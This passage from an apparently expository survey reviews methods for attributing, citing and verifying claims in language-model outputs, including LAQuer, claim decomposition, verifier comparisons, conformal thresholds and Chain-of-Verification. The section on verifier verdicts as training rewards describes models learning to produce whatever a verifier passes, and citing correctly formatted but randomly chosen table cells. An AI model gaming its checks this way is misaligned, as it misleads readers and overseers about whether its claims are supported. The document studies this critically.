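Human annotators agreed fairly well with ALiiCE's verdicts on factual questions, with a kappa of 0.71 for recall and 0.62 for precision (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They also noticed answers whose citations were correct but useless to a reader, a problem that none of the metrics detects.

### Letting the reader pick the words: LAQuer

SCIFI and ALiiCE deal with citations that the system places in advance. Hirsch and colleagues point out that nobody can predict which fact a reader will want to check. In their task, Localized Attribution Queries (LAQuer), the reader highlights any words in the finished text and the system finds the source phrases that support them.

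In an answer about labelling genetically modified food, a reader might highlight "They deserve to know what they are eating". The system first replaces "They" with "consumers", then prompts a language model to copy out the phrases that support the rewritten claim. A passage that also uses only "they" is therefore not enough.

The tests simulated highlights without human readers. GPT-4o split generated texts into facts, and a program matched the facts to words in the text. For long answers to questions, when the system searched complete sources, it cut the text to read from 4,637 words to 38, excluding common words such as "the". An entailment model found support for 65.4% of the rewritten facts, down from 71.0%. For summaries of several documents, the text shrank from 1,682 words to 32, but the share of facts with support fell from 84.5% to 49.7%.

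The researchers also checked a small sample by hand and found larger losses, from 90.9% to 59.5% for answers and from 91.5% to 39.0% for summaries. The system often left out the broader context. In one case, it found phrases about the issues at a confirmation hearing but nothing showing that the hearing was for the Supreme Court. A second method matched the model's internal representations of the words in the answer and the source. It did much worse, with support of 18% or less when it searched complete documents.

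### Choosing the evidence before writing

One way to get short citations is to choose the evidence first and write from it. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divide the work into three steps:

1. Select phrases from the sources that answer the question or belong in the summary.
2. Sort the phrases into groups, one for each planned sentence, and put the groups in order.
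3. Write each sentence from its group, with the earlier sentences in view so that the text reads smoothly. The group becomes the sentence's citation.

For the reef sentence, the system might select the 1981 listing from A and the coral loss from B, group them, and write a sentence that combines them. The citation points to exact phrases in the sources but covers the whole generated sentence, so the reader still has to work out which phrase supports which claim.

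Slobodkin and colleagues tested the method with Google's Gemini model, using a version that merges the last two steps. They compared it with prompting the same model to cite whole documents as it wrote. Human annotators judged each sentence and timed themselves checking its citations.

| | Whole documents | Selected phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: average cited text per sentence | 844 tokens | 75 tokens |
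| Summaries: sentences with full support | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Summaries: checking time | 47 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Answers: average cited text per sentence | 2,153 tokens | 48 tokens |
| Answers: sentences with full support | 87.6% | 94.4% |
| Answers: checking time | 59 seconds | 35 seconds |

Checking was much faster in both tasks, while support rose for answers and fell for summaries. About 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the selected phrases or in an adjacent one. This can happen because the model still has access to the surrounding text when it writes. For the same reason, the order of the steps doesn't guarantee that a citation reflects what the model used, though it makes this more likely. The method also requires several model calls and longer prompts.

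### Short but sufficient citations

A cited phrase can contain the answer and still be too short to check a claim against. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of the year the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO World Heritage Site. The source passage names the reef in its first sentence. Its third sentence begins "Designated a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 1981" and then turns to climate change, bleaching and pollution. Citing the whole third sentence includes details the reader doesn't need and still doesn't identify the reef. Citing only "1981" is worse because it also leaves out what happened that year. Chen and colleagues would cite the opening clause of the third sentence together with the nearest earlier clause that names the reef.

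They applied this standard by hand to 800 question-and-answer examples from existing datasets, in three groups:

- In 120 examples, one complete source sentence is the right citation.
- In 280, the complete sentence contains irrelevant material that the citation should omit.
- In 400, the citation needs several separate pieces of text, either because the key sentence does not name its subject or because the answer combines facts from different places.

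Chen and colleagues set these proportions themselves, so half of all citations in ordinary use do not necessarily need several pieces.

Because they had so few examples, Chen and colleagues had larger language models write more and used a model trained on the hand-made set to filter out the bad ones. They then fine-tuned two small models on the combined data and scored, from 0 to 1, how much the words in the models' citations overlapped with those in the human citations. The overlap rose from 0.46 to 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.40 to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B. LongCite, a version of the same Llama model trained to cite whole sentences, scored 0.53, partly because it had learned a different standard. The experiment shows that small models can learn to imitate these citations, but it did not measure how long people take to use them.

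### How large a source segment should be

LongBench-Cite, a benchmark for answers drawn from long documents, requires the model to cite the relevant source sentences for each statement, and GPT-4o judges the citations' recall and precision (*SelfCite*, 2025). The benchmark combines these two scores into citation F1, their harmonic mean, and also tracks citation length to discourage needlessly long citations.

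In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether single sentences are a good unit for a model to cite. The team, from Johns Hopkins University, used 585 English questions from LongBench-Cite and four open models with between 8 and 120 billion parameters. They divided each document into numbered segments of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 consecutive sentences. The models always received the whole document, so only the size of the units they could cite changed. Together, the models produced 60,976 statements.

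Larger segments would normally give a model more text with each citation, so Wang and colleagues compared statements only with others that cited similar amounts of text. For example, they could group a statement citing eight separate sentences with one citing a single eight-sentence segment. They excluded statements that cited no sentences, only one, or at least 64, leaving 47,297 statements.

In 12 of 16 comparisons (four models, each tested on four ranges of cited text), citation F1 was highest with segments of four or eight sentences. In the other four, it was highest with segments of 16 or 32. The smallest available segment never gave the highest F1. For Llama 3.3 70B, in statements that cited 8 to 15 sentences, F1 rose from 0.37 with single sentences to 0.67 with eight-sentence segments. Choosing the segment size with the best F1 for each model barely changed the accuracy of the answers,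 by between −2.3% and +4.4%.

The reef passage suggests one reason. A four-sentence segment would contain both the reef's name and its listing date, whereas a model citing single sentences has to pick out each one separately. The best size also depended on the task. Among statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, Llama 70B did best with four-sentence segments on questions that require combining facts from different places, and with 16-sentence segments on summaries of government reports.

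However, part of the gain comes from how the benchmark calculates precision. A segment counts as correct if anything in it is relevant. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences that together fully support the claim, but only three are relevant. As eight separate citations, they have a precision of 3/8 and an F1 of 0.55. As one segment, they have a precision and F1 of 1, even though the reader gets the same text. The example is realistic, since the judge found only 30% to 39% of single-sentence citations relevant when models cited 8 to 15 sentences.

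Wang and colleagues reply that recall does not have this problem, because the judge reads all the cited text together, and that recall fell at the largest segment size in 14 of the 16 comparisons. This shows that bigger segments are not always better, but it does less to explain the improvement from one sentence to four or eight, where the smaller segments do worse mainly because of low precision. Their stronger argument is that a model could maximise its precision by citing only the most relevant sentence, but the models often cited others that did not help.

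Matching statements by the amount of text they cite also does not make them equally difficult. With eight-sentence segments, a simple claim with one citation falls into the group citing 8 to 15 sentences, whereas with single-sentence citations the model must list at least eight sentences for a claim to be in that group. For Llama 70B, the group had 1,077 statements with eight-sentence segments but only 339 with single sentences, and those 339 may well have been harder to support.

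Wang and colleagues avoid this grouping problem in another test, where they chose the best segment size for each type of task using half the questions, then applied it to the other half. F1 was 16% to 30% higher than with single-sentence citations, depending on the model. But this test did not hold the amount of cited text equal, and it used the same lenient precision measure.

Segment size can change which model scores highest. For statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, Llama 8B had an F1 of 0.54 with two-sentence segments, while Llama 70B had 0.40 and the 120-billion-parameter model had 0.39. With four-sentence segments, the larger models scored 0.68 and 0.69, and Llama 8B scored 0.55.

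The experiment did not vary where markers go in the generated text, so it is not evidence against citing parts of sentences. A system could put a marker after each half of the reef sentence and have each point to a four-sentence segment. Wang and colleagues also did not measure how easily people could check the citations. When they annotated 200 statements themselves, they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, while with citations of 16 or more sentences, their effort went into finding the relevant part. They present this as an impression and leave open which citation size is best for readers.

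### How quickly and how well people check

A few user studies have measured checking directly, though they tend to change several things at once. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, linked phrases in AI summaries of medical notes to the matching passages. When a reader pointed to "an abnormal heart sound", the interface highlighted the doctor's abbreviations for a heart murmur. Twenty people answered questions with and without the links. When the summary contained a hallucination, they took an average of 1.8 minutes with links and 2.9 without, and answered correctly 70% of the time with links and 12.5% without. They were no more confident with the links, however. The questions were deliberately tricky. The links were also precise about both the summary and the source, so the study cannot show which kind of precision mattered more.

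Highlighting also saved time in *HoT* (2025), where people checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading problems. They spent nearly 25% less time across 240 cases when the supporting facts were highlighted in the question and the answer.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tested, with eight people, a system that tries to show the minimum source text needed for an answer. Participants thought it showed the right amount 82% of the time. But some answers depend on a lot of text, and participants found long evidence hard to interpret even when the system had cut it to the minimum. When the evidence was insufficient, they often went back to searching the document by keyword.

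Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, ran a larger experiment with 162 people. Participants judged answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. The researchers had deliberately made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group had the whole article, another had three paragraphs that a search program had picked for their similarity to the answer, and a third group had a language model's explanation.

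| Evidence shown | Time per correct judgement | Correct judgements | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| Explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people who saw explanations accepted far too many answers and missed more errors. The model had been prompted to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. Showing three paragraphs saved more than a quarter of the time without this problem. For simple answers, such as where a study took place, the kind of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the whole article did significantly better than those with explanations. They also scored higher than those with three paragraphs, though that gap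 could have been due to chance.

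## Splitting a text into claims and judging each one

People in the last of those experiments needed an average of at least 25 seconds for each correct judgement. At that speed, a report with 300 claims would take more than two hours to check, so a verifier has to do most of the checking. It chooses the content to check, splits it into claims, restores missing context, finds evidence, gives a verdict on each claim and combines the verdicts. A mistake in one step can affect the final result even if later steps are done correctly. For example, if the verifier splits a sentence badly, it can judge the resulting claim correctly and still mislead the reader about the original sentence.

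### Choosing what to check

Some text makes no factual claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating everything as checkable means judging examples and hypothetical cases too, which can unfairly lower a model's score.

Opinions are harder to handle because they are often mixed with facts. The instructions in *TriQua* (2026) treat a report of an opinion as a fact about that opinion. "Critics described the movie as thrilling" becomes the claim that critics expressed a positive view, which a verifier can check against reviews. The instructions also cover sentences such as "The innovative Company X released Product Y", where the release can be checked but "innovative" is an opinion.

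### How finely to split

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires each claim to be indivisible, detailed enough to avoid ambiguity, verifiable, and understandable without the surrounding text. These requirements conflict, since a smaller claim tends to be more ambiguous and more dependent on its context.

Scored claim by claim, the faulty reef sentence gets 50%. A more aggressive program might split it into five claims instead of two:

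1. The Great Barrier Reef was listed by UNESCO.
2. The listing took place in 1983.
3. The Great Barrier Reef has lost coral.
4. The loss was a half.
5. The loss has happened since 1995.

Only the date fails now, so the score rises from 50% to 80%, even though the sentence and its error haven't changed. The claim that the reef has lost coral is close to trivial, because almost any survey would support it. "The loss was a half" is ambiguous, because it could refer to coral, area or species.

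A sentence can be false even when every fragment split from it is true. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which a program could keep whole or split into her status as a medallist, the event and the date. Suppose she came fifth in 1986 and won her medal in 1990. She was a medallist, she competed at the championships and she was there in 1986, so all three fragments pass. The paper also cites a comparison in which different methods split the same kind of biography into averages of 20 to 33 claims, which makes scores based on different splits hard to compare.

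One safeguard in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) is a prompt that requires every name, number, date, place and qualifier in the original to appear in at least one of the resulting facts. Another is to recheck each fact alongside the full claim. A verifier that sees the whole sentence about the athlete is more likely to read 1986 as the year of the medal.

### Restoring context

The second half of the reef sentence was missing only its subject. Other claims depend on a date given earlier in the text ("the following year") or on a sentence that limits their scope, such as an opening sentence that restricts a paragraph to shallow reefs.

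*DnDScore* (2024) restores such context with Gunjal and Durrett's two-prompt method. In response to the first prompt, a language model lists the ambiguities in a sentence. In response to the second, it uses that list to rewrite the sentence so that it stands alone. The rewrite should add as little as possible, because each extra detail can also fail verification. If a model expands "It was listed in 1981" to "The Great Barrier Reef, the world's largest reef system, was listed in 1981", a verifier may reject a correct date because the source doesn't mention the reef's size.

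In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the model restores a sentence's context before splitting it, and stops if it can't. It then identifies how the parts of the sentence are related. This matters because splitting "The reef lost coral because the water warmed" into a claim about coral and a claim about temperature, for example, would leave the causal link unchecked.

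### Giving each claim its own evidence

Splitting is supposed to make verdicts more accurate, but experiments have produced conflicting results. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the conflict to the evidence given for each claim. The researchers split 399 Twitter rumours about breaking news into 1,169 claims, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that settled each claim. The researchers then asked the open model Qwen3-14B whether each rumour was true or false, leaving out rumours that remained unverified.

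The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for true and false rumours, so a model can't do well by always choosing the more common answer.

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Its claims with correct verdicts, and all the evidence repeated after each | 0.587 |
| Its claims with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
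| Its claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Its claims with the model's own verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Its claims with the model's own verdicts, and all the evidence repeated after each | 0.434 |

Splitting gave a clear improvement only when the model had both the right evidence for each claim and the correct verdicts, which no working system has. Repeating all the evidence after every claim gave a gain small enough to be due to chance, and adding the model's own fallible verdicts made the results much worse. The last two rows come from a smaller test set and varied more between runs. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, splitting with repeated evidence and no verdicts reduced macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. Splitting is therefore unlikely to help much in a system that searches once for a whole paragraph and gives every claim the same documents.

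Splitting seems most useful for long texts that contain one wrong detail. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a verifier their company sells, which breaks a claim into parts and asks several models about each part. Of the 57 news summaries with unsupported content in one dataset, the verifier caught 33, while one of its component models, judging each summary as a whole, caught 21. AI agents attributed about half of the cases that only the verifier got right to its reading the summaries one sentence at a time, but no person checked that diagnosis.

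The same strictness hurt GauntletScore on a dataset of Wikipedia citations, where it accepted only 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for the component model. It often rejected supported claims over a fair paraphrase or a trivial missing detail.

### From verdicts to a cleaner text

A verifier can combine its verdicts by reporting the share of claims that pass, or by passing a sentence only if all its claims do. A system that edits text must decide what to do with each claim the verifier flags as unsupported.

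Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, of which 20 are unsupported. The verifier catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

- Of the 20 unsupported claims, it flags 16 and misses 4.
- Of the 80 sound claims, it flags 8 and passes 72.

If the system deletes all 24 flagged claims, 76 remain, of which 4 are unsupported. The unsupported share falls from 20% to about 5%, at the cost of 8 sound claims. In general, if u is the share of claims that are unsupported, c the share of those that the verifier catches and f the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags, the unsupported share after deletion is

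$$\frac{u(1-c)}{u(1-c)+(1-u)(1-f)}=\frac{0.04}{0.04+0.72}\approx 5.3\%$$

As drafts improve, sound claims make up a larger share of what the system deletes. If only 5 of the 100 claims are unsupported, the same verifier catches 4 of them but also flags 9 or 10 sound ones, so about 70% of the deleted claims are sound. At that point it makes more sense to send flagged claims to a person, or to look for a better source, than to delete them.

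### Kinds of verifier

The oldest method in common use for judging claims is an entailment model, the classifier behind φ in the earlier formulas. It takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. A newer approach is to train a small model specifically to compare claims with documents. The best-known example is MiniCheck, which Tang, Laban and Durrett trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims and released in 2024. According to Hobbs and Hinson, MiniCheck showed that a small model could match GPT-4 at this task.

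Later comparisons support that. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports a macro-F1 of 0.827 for MiniCheck and 0.840 for GPT-4o on about 3,000 human-labelled claims from biographies. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), MiniCheck equalled or beat GPT-4o on eight of eleven datasets. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model given only instructions, scored at least ten points below MiniCheck on every dataset, so MiniCheck's training evidently matters.

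MiniCheck works better on some subjects than on others. *FISCAL* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter version on financial claims, where it recognised only 58% of the supported ones and had an F1 of 67. Further training on synthetic financial examples raised the F1 to 86. On two other financial datasets, F1 rose by less, from 60 to 71 and from 53 to 61.

A general language model needs no special training, only a prompt containing the claim, the source and the question, but it is usually slower and costs more. In 2026 several companies released decision models, which are in between and answer a question with a probability instead of text. In mid-November they held the top five places on the public leaderboard for LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 human-labelled claims from eleven datasets.

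The leaderboard ranks systems by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a verifier keeps and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Hobbs and Hinson also published the two shares separately for a sample of 2,992 claims. The last two columns of the table apply those shares to the draft with 80 sound and 20 unsupported claims.

| Verifier | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy | Sound claims lost (of 80) | Unsupported claims missed (of 20) |
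|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% | 8.8 | 6.7 |
| General frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% | 16.2 | 4.1 |
| GauntletScore, which combines all three | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 14.0 | 4.5 |

The frontier model and decision model A are less than one point apart in balanced accuracy, but the frontier model would delete almost twice as many sound claims to catch about two more unsupported ones. The better choice depends on the job. A medical publisher might accept those deletions, while an editor who keeps seeing good sentences flagged will start to ignore the tool.

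The verifier in the worked example has rates of 80% and 90%, so its balanced accuracy would be 85%. No system on the leaderboard averaged above 80%. On ExpertQA, one of the eleven datasets, the leading systems all scored about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Verifiers that search

All these verifiers need someone to supply the evidence, but a verifier can also search for it. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a text into small facts and reports the share that a reliable reference source supports. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the fixed source with web search. It checks each claim separately, which can take 13 calls per claim: two to make the claim self-contained and check its relevance, five to write search queries, five to run them and one for the verdict.

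This is wasteful when several claims concern the same thing, since the system keeps finding the same pages. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained a small model to avoid the repetition. It works through a text as follows:

1. It lists the claims, labels each with the person or thing it concerns, and records high, medium or low confidence in its ability to judge the claim.
2. It groups claims that share a label.
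3. If its confidence is high for every claim in a group, it judges the group without searching. Otherwise it runs a search for the whole group.
4. It condenses the search results into a short note, which stays in view for later claims.
5. It gives a verdict on every claim.

Both claims in the reef sentence would fall into one group. If the model were sure about the UNESCO date but unsure about the coral, it would search for evidence on the whole group and could use the results to check both claims.

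Claude Opus 4.8 created the training examples by working through the procedure with access to the correct verdicts, and the researchers kept 1,447 of the transcripts. They compared EAVer with older systems running on GPT-4.1 and with models that did not search. The table gives accuracy on FaStFact-Bench, a human-annotated benchmark that was not used in training. False support is the share of unsupported claims that a verifier marks as supported. Search counts are averages over this benchmark and a second one.

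| Verifier | Searches per text | Macro-F1 | False support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without search | 0 | 54.3 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer, trained from Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

EAVer did best on both measures and used about a fifth as many searches as VeriFastScore, which used the next fewest. Without the confidence rule, EAVer searched almost twice as often on this benchmark, and its macro-F1 fell to 72.2. Even with the rule, it accepted more than a third of unsupported claims, and on the second benchmark it accepted slightly more of them than VeriFastScore did (42% against 38%).

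The model's confidence was also an imperfect guide to its accuracy. On the second benchmark, its verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims are deceptively familiar and lead to vague searches. For example, a search for "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922" can return pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922. Low-confidence claims often contain unusual names, which make searches precise.

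When the model skips the search, it judges the claim from memory, so the reader has no source to check. "Supported" then means only that the model rated the claim true, which is a much weaker standard than support from a cited document.

### Whether citation checking needs a frontier model

Checking a citation is easier in one respect, because the system already has the cited page. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at PricewaterhouseCoopers tested whether cheap models can check citations well enough. They generated a report on 25 topics, ranging from calculus to Antarctic penguins, and altered about 60% of its cited claims. Some edits changed a date or reversed cause and effect, while others cited a real page on the wrong subject. One altered claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a textbook page that defines it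 as an infinite one.

This produced 624 claim-citation pairs. Six models judged whether each cited page was relevant to its claim and whether it supported the claim. A human reviewer then checked all 1,248 decisions and settled the 378 on which the models had disagreed. The table gives the F1 scores of the eight models tested for recognising relevant pages and supported claims, and their cost relative to the cheapest.

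| Model | Relevance F1 | Support F1 | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.649 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.724 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.710 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.671 | 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.708 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.670 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.726 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.750 | 49 |

Price did not predict accuracy well. GPT-5-mini was best at judging relevance and cost about 1/23 as much as Opus 4.6. On judgments of support, the confidence intervals of all eight models overlapped.

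The experiment is a good reason to try a cheap model first, but it does not establish that cheap and expensive models judge support equally well. Only 18.4% of the pairs, about 115, were supported, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between models. The leaders on relevance and support, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.6, had also helped produce the first set of labels. Leung and colleagues argue that this did not drive their findings, because one of the two is cheap and the other expensive. On the decisions that the human reviewer had to settle, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but Opus fell behind GPT-5.4-mini on support (0.672 against 0.780). All the claims also came from one deliberately difficult report.

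The models' main weakness was rejecting citations that did support their claims, at rates from 18% (GPT-5.4-mini) to 47% (GPT-OSS-120B). They were better at catching altered claims, rejecting about 86% of even the subtlest ones and nearly all of those that reversed the truth.

### Choosing a threshold

The rate of unsupported citations that a study reports depends heavily on its verifier, because verifiers differ so much in strictness. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five verifiers on the same AI-written answers to scientific questions. The most lenient flagged about 3% of citations as unsupported, and the strictest flagged up to about 18%. When one verifier flagged a citation, another passed it 60% to 80% of the time.

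The researchers also tested the verifiers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had labelled.

| Verifier | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge attribution | 90% | 54% |
| The checker from OpenScholar, a system that answers scientific questions | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 30% | 96% |
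| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

On the 100-claim draft, DeBERTa would miss fewer than one of the 20 unsupported claims but delete 60 of the 80 supported ones. The higher rates that strict verifiers report are therefore largely due to false alarms. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa were about equally good at scoring supported claims above unsupported ones. They differed mainly in the score below which they reject a claim, and an operator can change that threshold.

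Goo and colleagues set the threshold with a method called split conformal calibration. It needs a set of n citations that people have judged unsupported. The verifier scores each from 0 to 1 for how likely the source is to support the claim, and the program sorts the scores from lowest to highest, s₍₁₎ to s₍ₙ₎. To catch a share 1 − α of unsupported citations, the threshold is

$$\tau=s_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

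where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90%, k is 90, so the system flags any citation that scores no higher than the 90th lowest. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same population as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the threshold. The argument works even for a poor verifier, but a poor verifier will flag more sound citations along the way. Flagged citations that the system cannot repair go to a person for review.

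The method met its targets of catching 90%, 94% and 98% of unsupported citations on held-out examples from the dataset the researchers had used to set the threshold. The unsupported citations in that dataset were easy to spot because they paired claims with unrelated passages from the same paper. On a dataset where the passages were on the right topic but did not support the claims, the 90% threshold caught only 37% of unsupported citations, and the 98% threshold caught only 61%. Real citation errors tend to resemble these harder cases, so an operator has to label examples from the system's own output, use them to set a new threshold, and accept that people will have more citations to review.

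### Verdicts as training rewards

When a verifier filters a finished draft, each mistake affects one claim, but when its verdicts are used as rewards in reinforcement learning, the model learns to produce whatever the verifier passes, including claims it consistently passes by mistake. In the ALCE experiment, choosing the best-scoring answer was enough to inflate the automatic score, and training optimizes for the score much more strongly. Leung and colleagues did not train a model to test this, but they expect a model to write more bad citations if the verifier passes them, and to hedge or cite less if the verifier rejects good ones.

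Developers usually combine the verdict with other rewards. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, trained small models to answer questions about tables and to cite the cells behind each step of their reasoning. The reward is

$$R=R_{\text{ans}}+0.3R_{\text{cite}}+0.5R_{\text{faith}}+0.2R_{\text{pars}}+R_{\text{fmt}}$$

R_ans measures how closely the answer matches the reference. R_cite is the share of cited cells that exist in the table, whatever they contain. R_faith comes from the verifier, an entailment model that estimates how likely the cited cells are to support the step. R_pars gives full marks for citing up to three cells in a step and falls to zero at eight, which discourages citing the whole table. R_fmt subtracts a point if a program can't read the output. With this reward, the average support score across six models rose from 0.22 to 0.83. But the same entailment model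 provided both R_faith and the final score, so some of the gain may come from learning to fit that model's biases. No human evaluation has yet tested this.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search and write long reports. Half of its reward depends on how well a report meets a list of content requirements (the rubric):

$$R=0.5R_{\text{rubric}}+0.2R_{\text{format}}+0.2R_{\text{cite}}+0.1R_{\text{search}}$$

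R_format covers the structure of the output, and R_search rewards up to six uses of the search tools. Within R_cite, 60% depends on a language model's judgement of each claim. The judge gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and separately rates whether the source is relevant. An uncited claim scores 0 for support if the judge classifies it as needing a citation. The other 40% depends on form: whether citations point to documents the model retrieved, whether the cited text is long enough to be meaningful, and the number and even spread of citations.

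Judgements of support and relevance therefore determine only 12% of the total reward. Even so, during reinforcement learning, citation precision on a benchmark of scientific questions rose from 84% to 92%, and citation recall rose from 61% to 72%.

Models can earn rewards of this kind with citations that give no real support. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy removed R_faith, the models still cited real cells in the correct format but chose them essentially at random.

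## A model that questions its own draft

In Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues published in 2023, a model checks its own draft by answering questions about it from memory, so it doesn't need a document to compare each claim with, as a verifier does. The method assumes that a model may get a fact wrong in a long answer but right when asked about that fact alone.

### The four steps

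1. Draft. The model answers the user as usual.
2. Plan. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the facts in it.
3. Answer. It answers those questions.
4. Revise. It reads the draft, the questions and the new answers, and writes a corrected version.

In one example from the paper, the model's draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When the model answers a separate question about each person's birthplace, it gives Chicago for Clinton and Boston for Bloomberg, so neither belongs in the revised list.

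Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four variants, which differ mainly in what the model's context contains when it answers a checking question. The last column shows the number of model calls needed for n questions.

| Variant | What the model sees while answering | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, the questions and its earlier answers | 3 |
| Two-step | All the questions and its earlier answers, but not the draft | 4 |
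| Factored | One question and nothing else | n + 3 |
| Factor-and-revise | One question and nothing else; a further prompt then compares each answer with the draft | 2n + 3 |

The draft is hidden because language models tend to repeat what is in their prompt. Factored answering, where each question gets its own prompt, also stops one wrong answer from influencing the next.

The comparison in factor-and-revise can also go wrong, as the paper's own example shows. The draft mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845, the checking question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. Dhuliawala and colleagues present this as an inconsistency that the model should detect, but both dates are right and refer to different events.

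### The reef sentence without its sources

Suppose a model writes the reef sentence from memory, with the wrong date and no citations. The factored variant would then run as follows:

1. The draft gives 1983 as the year of listing and half as the coral loss since 1995.
2. The model plans two questions: "When did UNESCO list the Great Barrier Reef?" and "How much coral has the Great Barrier Reef lost since 1995?"
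3. It answers each question in a fresh prompt.
4. It compares the answers with the draft and revises.

If the first answer is 1981, the model has a reason to change the date, but if the answer is 1983 again, the error stays. The method can also introduce an error when the draft is right and the separate answer is wrong, because the revision might replace the correct date.

The second question still depends partly on the draft, because it takes "since 1995" from it. If that year is wrong, the question repeats the error.

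### What it did for Llama 65B

Dhuliawala and colleagues ran their experiments on Llama 65B, an open model from early 2023, so the results may not hold for current models. They scored the model's biographies with FActScore, the share of facts that a reference source supports.

| Method | FActScore | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 |
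| Factor-and-revise | 71.4 | 12.3 |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough count of the facts in each version. The average draft had about 9.3 supported facts and 7.3 unsupported ones. After factor-and-revise, it had about 8.8 supported and 3.5 unsupported, so the method removed about half of the unsupported facts and few of the supported ones.

The trade-off was worse for list questions. On 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", with answers taken from Wikidata, precision rose from 0.17 to 0.29 with the joint variant, 0.32 with the factored one and 0.36 with the two-step one. With the two-step variant, wrong names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38, so the revised lists averaged about one name and most of the names were still wrong.

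On questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and when, factored checking raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46. Deleting answers cannot raise recall, so the model must also have added some correct answers that its drafts lacked.

Open questions worked better than yes/no questions. On a harder set of lists, the factored variant had a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. In examples from ChatGPT, the model tended to agree with whatever a yes/no question proposed. A question like "Did UNESCO list the reef in 1983?" also includes the date from the draft, which factored answering is supposed to hide. Consistent with this, the wording made no difference in the joint variant (0.15 either way), where the model already had access to the draft.

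### The argument for independent checks

The case for the method has three parts:

- A model is more accurate when it answers a narrow question than when it states the same fact in a long answer.
- A model that cannot see its draft cannot copy the draft's mistakes.
- So if the separate answer differs from the draft, the draft is probably wrong, and the separate answer is the better guess.

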